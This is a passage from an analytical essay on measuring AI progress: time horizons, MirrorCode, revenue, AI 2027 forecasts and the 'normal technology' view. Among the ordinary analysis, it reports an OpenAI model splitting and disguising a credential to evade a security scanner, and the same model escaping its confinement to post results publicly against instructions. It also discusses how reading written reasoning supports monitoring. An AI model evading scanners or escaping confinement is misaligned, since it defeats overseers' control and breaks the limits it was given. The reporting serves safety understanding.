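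The most quoted result concerns gotree, a program of about 16,000 lines that biologists use to work with evolutionary trees. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* estimates that a software engineer without AI would need two to 17 weeks. According to Timothy Lee, METR pays at least $50 an hour to the people it times, so even two 40-hour weeks would cost at least $4,000 in wages.

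Two details slightly weaken the comparison. First, the best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, and MirrorCode counts a task as solved only when every test passes, so this one was strictly a failure. Epoch AI reasonably calls the rebuilt program near-perfect, since the failed test concerned a rarely used command for editing dates. Second, the human time is an estimate. The gap between two weeks and 17 weeks is about three doublings, or a little over a year of progress at METR's rate for models since 2023.

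Clark reports in *Import AI 466* that 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect attempt, and another four had an attempt that passed more than 99% of the tests. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 had the best overall score at launch, 56%. The developers estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%. Epoch AI's current leaderboard leaves out the smallest programs and allows up to ten times as much text per attempt as most of the original evaluations did, so its scores can't be used to extend that comparison.

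MirrorCode covers Claude Opus 4.7, which had no horizon on METR's chart. It also gives agents far larger budgets than most coding tests, which often cap spending at $1 to $10 per task. Caps that low may affect the results more than the model's ability does. One MirrorCode run cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks the results matter beyond coding because the agents worked out how an unfamiliar system behaved by experimenting with it. He thinks future systems might learn to reproduce much else that they interact with. The case against this reading is that the tasks are unusual, since the agent has a working copy of exactly what it must build and can check any detail in seconds. Engineers don't normally have a finished version of the product the customer wants. Timothy Lee points out that in real workplaces it is often unclear what needs doing, goals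 change along the way, and people may not agree afterwards whether the work was good.

The original programs are public, so models may have seen their code in training. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that agents rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed to rebuild others they showed signs of having memorised. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation doesn't explain most of the results, but can't rule out that memorisation helped.

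### The horizon without written reasoning

Researchers can also measure a time horizon for tasks that models solve without writing down intermediate steps. This horizon has doubled about every 373 days. At that rate it grows about fourfold in two years, while a horizon that doubles every 131 days grows nearly fiftyfold.

The difference matters for oversight because, if a model has to write down its steps to do difficult work, a person or another AI system can read them and may notice a harmful plan before the model carries it out. Clark describes a case at OpenAI in which a model was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A security scanner recognised an access credential and blocked the model. The model then split the credential into two pieces, disguised them and put them back together while its program was running. It wrote in its reasoning that it was doing this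 to get past the scanner.

If a model could plan the same manoeuvre without writing anything, a monitor could check only its actions. The slow doubling of the horizon without written reasoning suggests that the longest tasks still depend on written steps, which is reassuring for anyone who relies on reading them. It can't show whether those steps are complete or honest. The horizon is also still growing, so the plans a model can form without writing them down get longer each year, even if they remain much shorter than those it can form with written reasoning.

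### Revenue and adoption

Revenue shows whether people find AI models useful enough to pay for, which test scores can't show. In *An update on AI’s most important number*, Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026) track the annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, meaning what recent sales would come to over a full year. They add the two companies' figures together because some of Anthropic's growth came from overtaking OpenAI. The combined rate tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August.

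They offer two readings of these figures. One is that coding agents became good enough for widespread use in late 2025, setting off a burst of sales that will fade as the market fills up. OpenAI's revenue followed a similar pattern after ChatGPT's launch, growing more than tenfold in a year before growth slowed to threefold. The other is that each improvement in the models opens another market before the last one is full, in which case revenue could keep growing at rates no industry of this size has sustained. Total sales of generative AI are already about a thousandth of the world economy. If they tripled every year, they would match the present world economy in about six years, a projection that You and Bye call very naive. They use it to show that within that time either growth must slow or AI will have changed the economy beyond recognition.

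Both readings fit positions in the wider AI risk debate. The first is close to what the normal-technology camp would expect, since most technologies have spread until their market filled up. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the AI Futures Project used revenue, time horizons and test scores to check how accurate its scenario had been so far.

Revenue growth alone can't show which is right. Sales would keep rising for some time even if models stopped improving tomorrow, because many potential customers haven't started using them. Usage figures are similarly ambiguous. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled, which could reflect better models or just more people trying them. It would be informative if capability stalled while revenue kept growing, or if revenue stalled while capability kept improving.

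### Comparing the measurements

| Measurement | Kind | What it counts | Recent figure | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Test performance | Scores on dozens of tests, combined | Record of 174 in November 2026 | Whether equal steps on the scale are equal progress |
| Training compute | Input | Calculations used to train a model | Doubling about every five months | How much capability extra compute buys, and whether chip supply can keep up |
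| MirrorCode | Test performance | Programs rebuilt without their source code | 56% for the best model at launch | Whether skill at exactly specified tasks carries over to other work |
| Horizon without written reasoning | Test performance | Human time for tasks solved with no written steps | Doubling about every 373 days | How much written reasoning reveals about a model's plans |
| Revenue | Effect in the world | Annual rate of sales at OpenAI and Anthropic | $105 billion in August 2026 | Whether growth comes from better models or wider adoption |

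Fast-automation forecasters rely most on test performance, to estimate when AI will be able to do AI research, and on compute, to help judge whether the trend can continue. Measures of real-world effects are more useful to the normal-technology camp, because only they can show how far AI's impact lags behind its capability.

Measurement critics have the least to object to in compute and revenue, because calculations and dollars are ordinary units and doubling either has a clear meaning. But neither series measures capability directly, and inferring capability from them brings back the problem of how to measure it. The estimates by Ho and colleagues, which range from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement, illustrate this problem.

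These measurements don't independently confirm one another. You and Bye describe a loop in which better models bring in more revenue, revenue pays for more compute, and compute produces better models. While the loop holds, all of the measurements will tend to rise together. If investors lost confidence, spending on compute could fall first, and test scores might not reflect the drop for a year or more.

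### Alignment has no comparable series

None of these series tracks alignment (how reliably models do what their developers and users intend), and no measurement of it has gained similar acceptance. One reason is that existing tests miss important failures. Clark quotes OpenAI's account of a model released only for limited internal use, in which staff saw "unwanted behavior that our existing deployment evaluations had not captured." Showing that a model won't misbehave, even in situations the test's designers never thought of, is also harder than showing that it has rebuilt a program.

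A model can also succeed at a task while violating a restriction, and a capability score would record only the success. OpenAI asked the same model to work on a public challenge in training a small language model and told it to report its results only on the company's internal messaging system. The model found a method that significantly improved training. It then spent an hour looking for a weakness in the software that confined it, escaped, and posted its results on a public website, as specified in the challenge's instructions.

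Clark argues that the more actions a system takes, the harder it is to tell harmless behaviour from subversive behaviour, so the growth in task length that METR's chart records makes alignment harder to measure. Alignment also has no obvious unit. Hours of human work can roughly compare a software repair with a research problem, but nobody has agreed how many minor deceptions equal one escape from a secure system. Tadepalli finds no agreed yardstick even for research automation, which ought to be easier to measure, and each developer publishes different statistics.

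After these incidents, OpenAI paused its internal use of the model and built new tests from records of them. Such tests should catch the failures the company already knows about. But results from each new set of tests can't be compared directly with earlier results, and if a later model does better on the set, it may be safer or it may now fail in ways the tests don't cover.

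## The view that the trend leads to automated AI research within years

Fast-automation forecasters begin with the fact that METR's tasks resemble much of the work inside an AI company, such as writing the code for an experiment, running it, and finding out why it failed. They argue that if the horizon on such tasks keeps doubling, an agent will eventually be able to do most of an AI engineer's job. The company could then run thousands of copies, which would help build a better model. That model would speed up work on the next one, and progress would depend less and less on how many skilled people the company can hire.

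AI does not have to be good at everything to automate AI research. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an Asterisk essay written with Narayanan and Kapoor, three *AI 2027* authors said they would not be very surprised if AI systems still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. They also accepted that there is an important gap between test scores and usefulness, but they think it is smaller than Narayanan and Kapoor do. They count HCAST and RE-Bench, which supply most of METR's longer tasks, as important evidence about AI research in particular.

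### How long a task is long enough

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) used this argument to estimate dates for *AI 2027*. They forecast the arrival of a superhuman coder, which they define as an AI system that a company could use to run 30 agents for every human research engineer it employs, using 5% of its computing power. Each agent must finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The agents must be able to carry out experiments but need not be good at choosing them.

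METR's original paper used a horizon of one month, about 167 working hours, as its threshold for very capable AI. The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* recounts that METR chose this partly because new employees start to produce value after about a month. Eli Lifland set a much higher threshold, guessing that an agent could automate large coding projects if it succeeded 80% of the time at real work that takes the best people six months. Because METR's tasks come with clear feedback and their lengths are based on newcomers' times rather than those of the best experts, Lifland raised the requirement on METR's scale to ten years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. The upper end allows for the possibility that METR's tasks are so much tidier than real ones that only an extremely long horizon on them would match a few months of real work.

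Nikola Jurkovic, who has worked at METR, estimated the horizon needed to automate AI research at six weeks, with a range from 16 hours to two working years. Jurkovic based this on METR's human workers, who had a horizon of only about 90 minutes when scored by the same method as the models, because they often failed or gave up on longer tasks. If skilled people score 90 minutes, an agent may not need a ten-year horizon to replace them.

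### From a horizon to a date

The simpler of the two *AI 2027* models starts from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025 and a doubling time of 4.5 months (range 2.5 to 9). Lifland and Jurkovic chose 4.5 months as a compromise between METR's long-run figure of seven months and the faster doubling since 2024.

Ten working years are 20,000 hours, which is just over 16 doublings from 15 minutes. At 4.5 months per doubling, the trend reaches that length in about 73 months, in spring 2031. It reaches Jurkovic's six weeks, or 240 hours, after ten doublings, at the end of 2028.

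The forecasters also thought growth might be superexponential, with Lifland giving this a 45% chance and Jurkovic 40%. In that case, the model makes each doubling take 10% less time than the one before, so the first takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, and the third about 3.6. The horizon then reaches six weeks in August 2027 and ten years in April 2028. The two forecasters' requirements differ by a factor of about 80, which adds more than two years on the steady trend but only about eight months on the accelerating one. Even an infinite number of such doublings would take only 45 months (4.5 divided by 0.1), so a horizon of any length would arrive by December 2028.

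The full simulation draws each quantity from its range thousands of times. It adds about four months for the agents to become fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one because companies' internal models are better than their released ones. It also accounts for AI speeding up research along the way, which makes a large difference. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced this simulation, reports that with Lifland's middle values the simulation produced a superhuman coder in January 2027 on the accelerating trend and September 2028 on the steady one.

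A bug in the code caused some of that speed. In the forecasters' example, AI halfway to a superhuman coder should have multiplied the pace of progress by 1.87, but the code multiplied it by 3.06. The bug moved a median forecast by about nine months.

Lifland trusted the second *AI 2027* model more, because it lists the differences between tests and real work instead of combining them into one very long horizon. The model starts when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, which the forecasters projected for 2026 from a trend line. It then adds time for each remaining obstacle. The table gives the middle estimates, in months of progress at the 2024 pace. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, made its own estimates.

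| What AI must still learn to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish tasks of about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Work in very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work from vague goals, without ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Handle several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Master one company's specialised work | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Become fast and cheap enough | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
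| Anything the forecasters have missed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

Lifland's estimates add up to about three and a half years of progress and FutureSearch's to more than six. They differ most on working without ready-made tests. FutureSearch pointed out that in RE-Bench, agents checked their score 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts checked 3.4 times. An agent that relies so heavily on a scoring program may do much worse without one. Lifland expected most of the skill to carry over, but gave a range from under a month to almost four years. Lifland also admitted being repeatedly surprised by how fast AI improved on easily checked tasks and how much less it changed real work.

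### Why later doublings might be easier

The case for superexponential growth is that multiplying the length of the tasks an AI agent can do should require fewer new skills as the tasks get longer. An agent that can work for one second must learn many skills before it can work for a day. Going from a year to a hundred thousand years is a slightly larger multiplication, but it should require far fewer new skills. *Beyond The Last Horizon* uses the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who spent twenty years building Facebook. The work took ordinary skills such as programming, hiring and raising money, not a single skill of working on twenty-year projects. It also took what the essay calls meta-skills: learning new skills, combining them and judging which one to use at a given moment. Once an AI system has the meta-skills, the argument goes, it can treat a project of any length as a series of shorter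 ones.

Lifland and Jurkovic themselves noticed the flaw in a related argument, that AI's horizon must eventually become infinite because AI will outperform people on tasks of every length. METR scores an agent on whether it succeeds, not on whether it beats a person, so the horizon stays finite as long as the agent fails more often on longer tasks, even if every human does worse. Lifland and Jurkovic still expected horizons to become enormous, but were unsure what that implied for the range they needed to forecast.

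In December 2025, *AI 2027*'s first author, Daniel Kokotajlo, leaned against reading the faster doubling since 2024 as evidence that the bend has begun. Other tests had sped up at the same time, although nobody expects scores on those to grow superexponentially. Companies had also just begun to spend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from whether it succeeded. They cannot keep increasing that spending as quickly once it makes up most of the cost of training, so growth might fall back to its older rate.

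The best argument that the trend will instead slow down also concerns practice. Present systems need far more examples than people do, and a billion attempts at a ten-hour task would take ten billion hours. If each longer horizon requires mass practice at that length, later doublings will take longer than earlier ones. *AI 2027* gave this only a 10% chance. That seems low, since its main argument is based on how people handle long projects. It conceded that this argument might not apply to AI, which had so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning.

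The forecast date for automated coding depends more on whether the trend is assumed to be steady or accelerating than on almost anything METR measures. With Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, assuming a steady trend instead of an accelerating one moved the date back five years, to 2034. But with a doubling time of about four months, the date was 2030 even with a steady trend.

### From automated coding to faster progress

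The newer model links the horizon to effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by gains in software efficiency. The horizon grows more slowly if companies run short of chips or money, and faster if AI speeds up research. The model's first milestone is the automated coder, an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using it for coding.

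The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that after METR's January revision, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland to 4.5. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* ("SWE" is software engineering) put the doubling time at roughly 3.5 months in 2025. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much. At four months per doubling, that judgment alone brings the milestone forward by about six months.

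Automated coding alone is not enough for runaway progress, because a company with unlimited programmers would still have to wait for experiments to finish on a limited number of chips. Progress would then be limited by the value of each experiment, so the model's second stage covers research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. This stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which makes all human researchers unnecessary. The third stage covers whether progress then keeps speeding itself up, which depends on whether AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find.

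With Lifland's middle settings, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last if better research taste were the only source of improvement. In 38% of simulations, the doublings got shorter instead. More chips and better coding also help. After allowing for factors outside the model, Lifland gave a 60% chance that superintelligence would follow automated coding within three years and a 30% chance that it would take less than one.

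Tadepalli's simulations produced a self-sustaining acceleration about half the time. Tadepalli explains that a rising horizon cannot guarantee one because AI must be able to do a growing share of research tasks and each chip must also produce a growing amount of research. If only the share grows, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and if only efficiency grows, the tasks that still need people limit progress. Tadepalli expresses each as a rate of return on research, and both must exceed one for progress to keep accelerating with no extra chips or people. METR's trend implies a return of 3.45 for the share of tasks (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22), but the return for efficiency is only 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). METR's chart is therefore evidence for the first condition but has little bearing on the second, which is more likely to fail.

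There is now some direct evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. METR estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the increase. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, and all of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. METR's estimate makes it hard to dismiss the claim that AI has begun to speed up AI research, but it covers one company and has a wide range. Even if AI has helped a company double its pace, the next doubling may be harder.

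### Why they use METR's chart despite its faults

The AI Futures Project considered other ways to forecast, including expert surveys and estimates based on the computing power of the human brain. Experts disagree, and their answers depend heavily on the question. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the automation of every occupation. The group thinks the brain-based estimates have a surprisingly good record but provide little information about what present systems can do. METR's chart tracks coding ability directly, and it covers a long enough period for the group to apply its rule of thumb that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. By that rule, a trend that began in 2019 can support a forecast for the early 2030s but not for 2050.

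Kokotajlo was still "quite nervous" about relying on the trend so much. Nobody knows whether automating AI research requires a horizon of a month or a hundred years. The people METR timed on long tasks seem to have been more skilled than those it timed on short ones. A model that improves on some tasks can also end up with a shorter horizon, because extra successes on short tasks can make the fitted curve steeper and move the point where it crosses 50% to a shorter task length. Kokotajlo guessed that these last two problems make little practical difference.

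The effect of an error that applies equally to every model is easy to check. ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at Lifland's rate, which matters little in a forecast that spans several years. A mistake about the required horizon or the shape of the curve would matter more.

In August 2026, the forecasters listed those two uncertainties as "huge weaknesses" and adopted coding uplift as their new favourite measure (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Coding uplift is the number of times faster engineers work with AI than without it. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was then 2, that the part above 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, the part above 1 would grow from 1 to 19 in a little over four doublings, or 21 months, reaching the level of an automated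 coder in May 2028. Forecasts from revenue and from METR's horizons gave similar dates.

The agreement between the three methods is only mildly reassuring, because the same people chose the settings for all of them, and the AI Futures Project admits that they may have unintentionally favoured their existing views. Today's uplift is also hard to measure. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in an internal survey, whereas a METR study measured between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low.

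METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) is a better test of whether the conclusion depends on the chart, because its model doesn't use time horizons. Thomas Kwa, who built it, objected that the AI Futures Model is far too sensitive to the horizon, since the setting for superexponential growth alone could move automated coding from 2028 to 2049. Kwa's model has eight settings instead of 33 and no superexponential growth in capability. It assumes that people concentrate on whatever AI cannot yet do, so if AI does a fraction f of the work, human effort goes 1 / (1 − f) times as far. Kwa put f between a quarter and a half in January 2026, which gives a multiplier of between 1.33 and 2. At 99% the multiplier is 100.

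In Kwa's median simulation, AI R&D automation reached 99% in 2032. Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalled or someone deliberately slowed it. The settings are educated guesses, and the model took about 15 hours to build and write up. It also assumes that gains in effective compute keep turning into automated work at a predictable rate, which is much of what sceptics dispute. Still, it shows that a forecaster can expect automated research within a decade without relying on the horizon or the most contested assumption about it.

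### Fast progress with a good ending

This argument does not determine whether the result is good. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a second ending to *AI 2027* to show "a more hopeful way things could end, starting from roughly the same premises." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote of aiming for superintelligence and a "glorious future" before METR published its chart, so a belief in fast progress can support optimism without relying on that chart.

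The forecasting models have no parameter for what AI systems want, so someone could become much more or less worried about that without changing any of the dates. However, Brendan Halstead, one of the AI Futures forecasters, thinks problems with alignment and with AI systems' judgment about what is true have already made the systems less useful to engineers. If those problems are solved more slowly than technical skill improves, he thinks they could become the main obstacle to automated coding and delay it.

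## The view that rising test scores are compatible with slow change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, even if METR's trend continues. They expect AI's capabilities to keep growing, and in the joint essay for Asterisk they accepted that models may match or beat experts on today's benchmarks by 2027 or 2028.

Narayanan and Kapoor set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. "Normal" here means comparable to electricity or the internet, not minor. Interest in the essay surged that August, after GPT-5 disappointed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor found the surge strange because they predict slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly, as they explained in a guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. One weak model or one breakthrough should therefore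 not change anyone's mind about their view.

### From a capability to its effects

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from research to economic change into four stages. In software, the capability is a model's skill at writing code, and the product is a coding agent that lets people use that skill. During early adoption, individual programmers learn to work with the agent. During adaptation, the last stage, firms, professions and laws reorganise around it. METR's chart measures only the capability. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), a keynote to machine learning researchers, Narayanan estimated that adaptation takes decades and said it had hardly begun even in software engineering.

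The main precedent for this view is the electric factory. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, and belts and gears carried its power to every machine. At first, owners replaced the engine with electric power, changed nothing else, and gained little. Electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened the first central power station. The gains came when owners rebuilt their factories around production lines, using electricity's ability to deliver power anywhere. This also required them to train and hire workers differently.

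Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish access to AI from use of it. A company can give a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but use can lag far behind. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, yet it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Almost a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. These figures predate much of the recent growth in use.

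*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply from the *AI 2027* side, argues that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, not the most cautious. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The surveys measured different things, so each side can cite a figure that supports its view.

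### What tests leave out

GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the American bar exam. Narayanan and Kapoor think this reveals little about whether it can practise law, because the exam mostly tests knowledge of the subject, and language models are good at recalling what they have memorised. It is easy to test whether a model can sort legal requests by area of law, because each request has a right answer. Automating the preparation of court filings would change the profession far more, but that skill is hard to test because good lawyers disagree about strategy.

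They see the same pattern in other fields, where tasks that are easier to score tend to be less like the work that defines a profession. This is a problem of construct validity, or whether a test measures what people take it to measure. They propose building products and studying how professionals use them in realistic conditions. When they wrote the essay, such studies generally found modest benefits, and AI usually helped people do their jobs instead of replacing them.

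People who hold this view do not think longer tasks settle how fast change will come. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) and three colleagues accepted that there is growing evidence that agents can work almost unaided on certain tasks for very long periods. They were responding to Google's announcement that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916. The prompt was many thousands of lines long, so whoever wrote it had already done part of the job. Google also did not report checking whether the agents had copied code from the many student operating systems online.

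In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) describe a software engineer's work as a sandwich with three layers, which are deciding what to build, executing it, and delivering something the team can answer for. AI has mostly compressed the middle layer. Narayanan estimates that this layer is perhaps a third of the work, so even instant, perfect coding would raise a team's output by only about half. They cite a study of 100,000 developers in which AI agents led to eight times as much code but only 30% more releases.

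Employment figures partly support this view. Software engineering jobs in the United States are still growing, but economists at the Federal Reserve estimate that they are growing about three percentage points a year more slowly than they would have without AI. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the estimate leaves out self-employed engineers. Even so, the effect is sizeable if, as this view holds, the technology's slowest stage has hardly begun.

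### Why rare errors matter so much

An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks might succeed every time on the same 70%, in which case an employer can give it those tasks and have people do the rest. Or it might have a 30% chance of failing on any task, in which case somebody has to check everything. Most tests give both kinds of agent the same score. GPT-5's results on METR's tasks were a mixture of the two patterns.

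Narayanan and Kapoor use the term "capability-reliability gap" for the difference between what a system can do and what it does dependably. Narayanan's team measured whether agents gave consistent results, coped with small changes, knew when they had failed, and failed in ways people could repair. On two benchmarks, reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points over about two years, while accuracy rose sharply. Narayanan concluded that for now an agent can be general-purpose, work without supervision, or do high-stakes work, in any combination of two but not all three.

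Learning is also slower when errors are harmful. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero took only a few hours to learn to play chess better than any human, because it could practise against itself and losing a game did no harm. Self-driving cars also improve by practising, but this took more than two decades because developers had to make each version safe enough for the road before it could collect the data for the next one.

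The problem may not show up at all in a laboratory test. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and the company's own tests seemed to show that it was highly accurate. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it relied partly on doctors having spotted the sepsis first.

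### Limits outside the laboratory

Much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so an AI agent has to learn it by working there. The agent may have to start again at the next firm, because companies guard their data and the law restricts the sharing of medical records. Regulators require evidence before they allow AI into medical devices and other high-risk uses. New treatments need clinical trials that can involve thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years, and a better model does not shorten the time patients take to respond to a drug.

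Narayanan and Kapoor add a limit that people could choose to keep. Even if agents became good enough to work without supervision, laws and professional norms could still hold a human responsible for the result, and that person would need time to understand it. They describe their view as a prescription as well as a prediction. This limit is the weakest of theirs as a forecast, because a firm under pressure from competitors may prefer to save the supervisor's salary. They think careless use is rare, and that stories of agents deleting company databases spread because they are shocking. But they call the lack of data on poorly supervised use one of the most critical gaps in knowledge about AI.

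They expect self-improving AI to run into these limits too. Narayanan separates four achievements that people often treat as one: AI that improves itself, AI that thinks like a human, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. A company might achieve the first by letting agents try thousands of small changes and keep those that make a model faster. That would not by itself produce good judgment about which problems to study, and it would not complete a clinical trial.

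In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Peter Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested such judgment by giving agents the main questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars to spend on models and computing. The researchers who wrote those papers reviewed the results and rejected both. According to an account in AI as Normal Technology, the agents proposed some impressive ideas but dropped them after trying them on poor data. They also left more than half their model budget unspent and answered criticism by adding caveats. The team acknowledged that two papers are a very small sample, that the reviewers knew AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach, and that Narayanan and Kapoor have a known position in the debate. It had recruited collaborators who disagreed with them.

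Narayanan and Kapoor use Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, to explain why such weaknesses could matter so much. If AI makes a fraction p of the work s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

If AI makes half of AI research a hundred times faster, research as a whole goes about twice as fast. If it speeds up 80% of the research that much, the whole goes almost five times as fast, and if it speeds up 99%, about fifty times.

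When s is very large, the formula becomes 1 / (1 − p), the multiplier in Thomas Kwa's forecasting model. The two sides therefore use the same arithmetic but disagree about p. Kwa expects the part of the work that AI can't do to shrink to almost nothing, while Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that new bottlenecks will appear as old ones disappear. For example, few people saw how much energy supply would matter to AI until companies began spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres.

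In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor admitted that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself. By July 2026 Narayanan was defending the framework as correct "unless and until" such a break with the past occurs. This qualification is significant because fast-automation forecasters predict that kind of break.

### What would change their minds

Some observations could refute this view, though no score on METR's chart would. Cotra and Narayanan discussed several in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* in April 2025. Narayanan would find it "super convincing" if a small team built an agent reliable enough to shop or plan a wedding, even if it were too slow and expensive to sell, because costs fall. If a general assistant could send emails and book flights without special preparation by 2026, that would be "a big shift". It would also count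 against the view if a company developed a practical skill, such as driving or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client, almost entirely in the laboratory.

Cotra then asked what Narayanan would think if outsiders could see that AI systems in AI companies' own offices were leading teams, making purchases and moving large sums of money. Narayanan replied that this would be "really strong evidence" and would substantially change many of the views they had discussed. METR's recent access to Anthropic might allow outsiders to look for such evidence. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed is relevant, but it doesn't show how much authority the company has handed over to AI systems.

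In the original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think people are already close to the limit of what is possible at these tasks. If AI clearly outperformed people at either, that would weaken their case against superintelligence more than their case for slow adoption.

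### Why they doubt there is a middle position

Many readers have looked for a compromise between *AI 2027* and this view. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that the two rest on different accounts of how technology changes society, so a mixture may be inconsistent. Asking what the world will look like in 2035 and writing a scenario makes sense if capability drives events, but the question has no useful answer yet if institutions and political choices drive them. For the same reason, they think that if their view is wrong, it is probably wrong as a whole. They also suggest that their view may already be the moderate one, since they compare AI to electricity and expect larger effects on work than many economists do.

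Some people combine parts of the two views. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts that AI will change employment slowly but thinks its dangers justify extraordinary government action. Responding in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan conceded that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". They rely instead on strengthening society's defences against misuse. They also acknowledge in their guide that a reader can consistently accept their economic argument and reject their safety argument. A middle position on how fast AI changes the economy may be hard to hold, but it is coherent to expect slow economic change and fast-growing dangers.

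### If agents could learn on the job

Today's language models generally do not learn from their work. A user's praise for an answer does not change the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, many researchers see this lack of continual learning as a major obstacle to general-purpose AI, and perhaps the biggest. If agents could learn continually, some of the limits would weaken much more than others.

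Reliability would probably improve most. Cotra thinks current agents lack one or two key abilities, such as noticing their own mistakes and learning from a few examples. An agent with those abilities might become reliable without millions of practice runs. Narayanan accepted that the gap need not take long to close, though he expects it will. Unwritten knowledge would also be less of a barrier, because an agent could learn a firm's habits as a new employee does.

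The AI Futures Project's main reply to the argument from real-world feedback is about learning efficiency. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some drive passably after ten or twenty hours. It argues that self-driving cars needed decades because their software learned far less from each example. If future systems learn as efficiently as people, most of the delay disappears.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that there may be no single breakthrough that makes AI learn quickly in every setting. Models can already learn from a few examples in a prompt, but only for a limited set of tasks. Narayanan added in the keynote that researchers working on continual learning mostly try to stop models forgetting, and focus less on making them think better about a problem over time. Narayanan, too, has expected all along that agents will learn to handle unusual cases on the job, by doing real tasks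 inside real organisations. The dispute is over how many attempts they will need, which METR's chart does not measure.

Laws, legal responsibility and clinical trials would change least. An agent that learned a hospital's routines in a week would still need permission to treat patients. The AI Futures Project replies that superintelligent systems could help persuade bureaucracies to cut red tape, but this assumes superintelligence has already arrived.

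These remaining limits are weakest inside AI companies, which face little regulation, understand the tools, and can try a new model on their own work as soon as it exists. Cotra worries that companies will use AI mainly to speed up their own research, so that the rest of the world sees little change until very capable systems appear. Narayanan thinks this is unlikely because much of the learning has to happen through deployment to the public. His reason would no longer hold if an agent could learn enough from work inside its own company.

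## The objection that the chart is not a sound measurement

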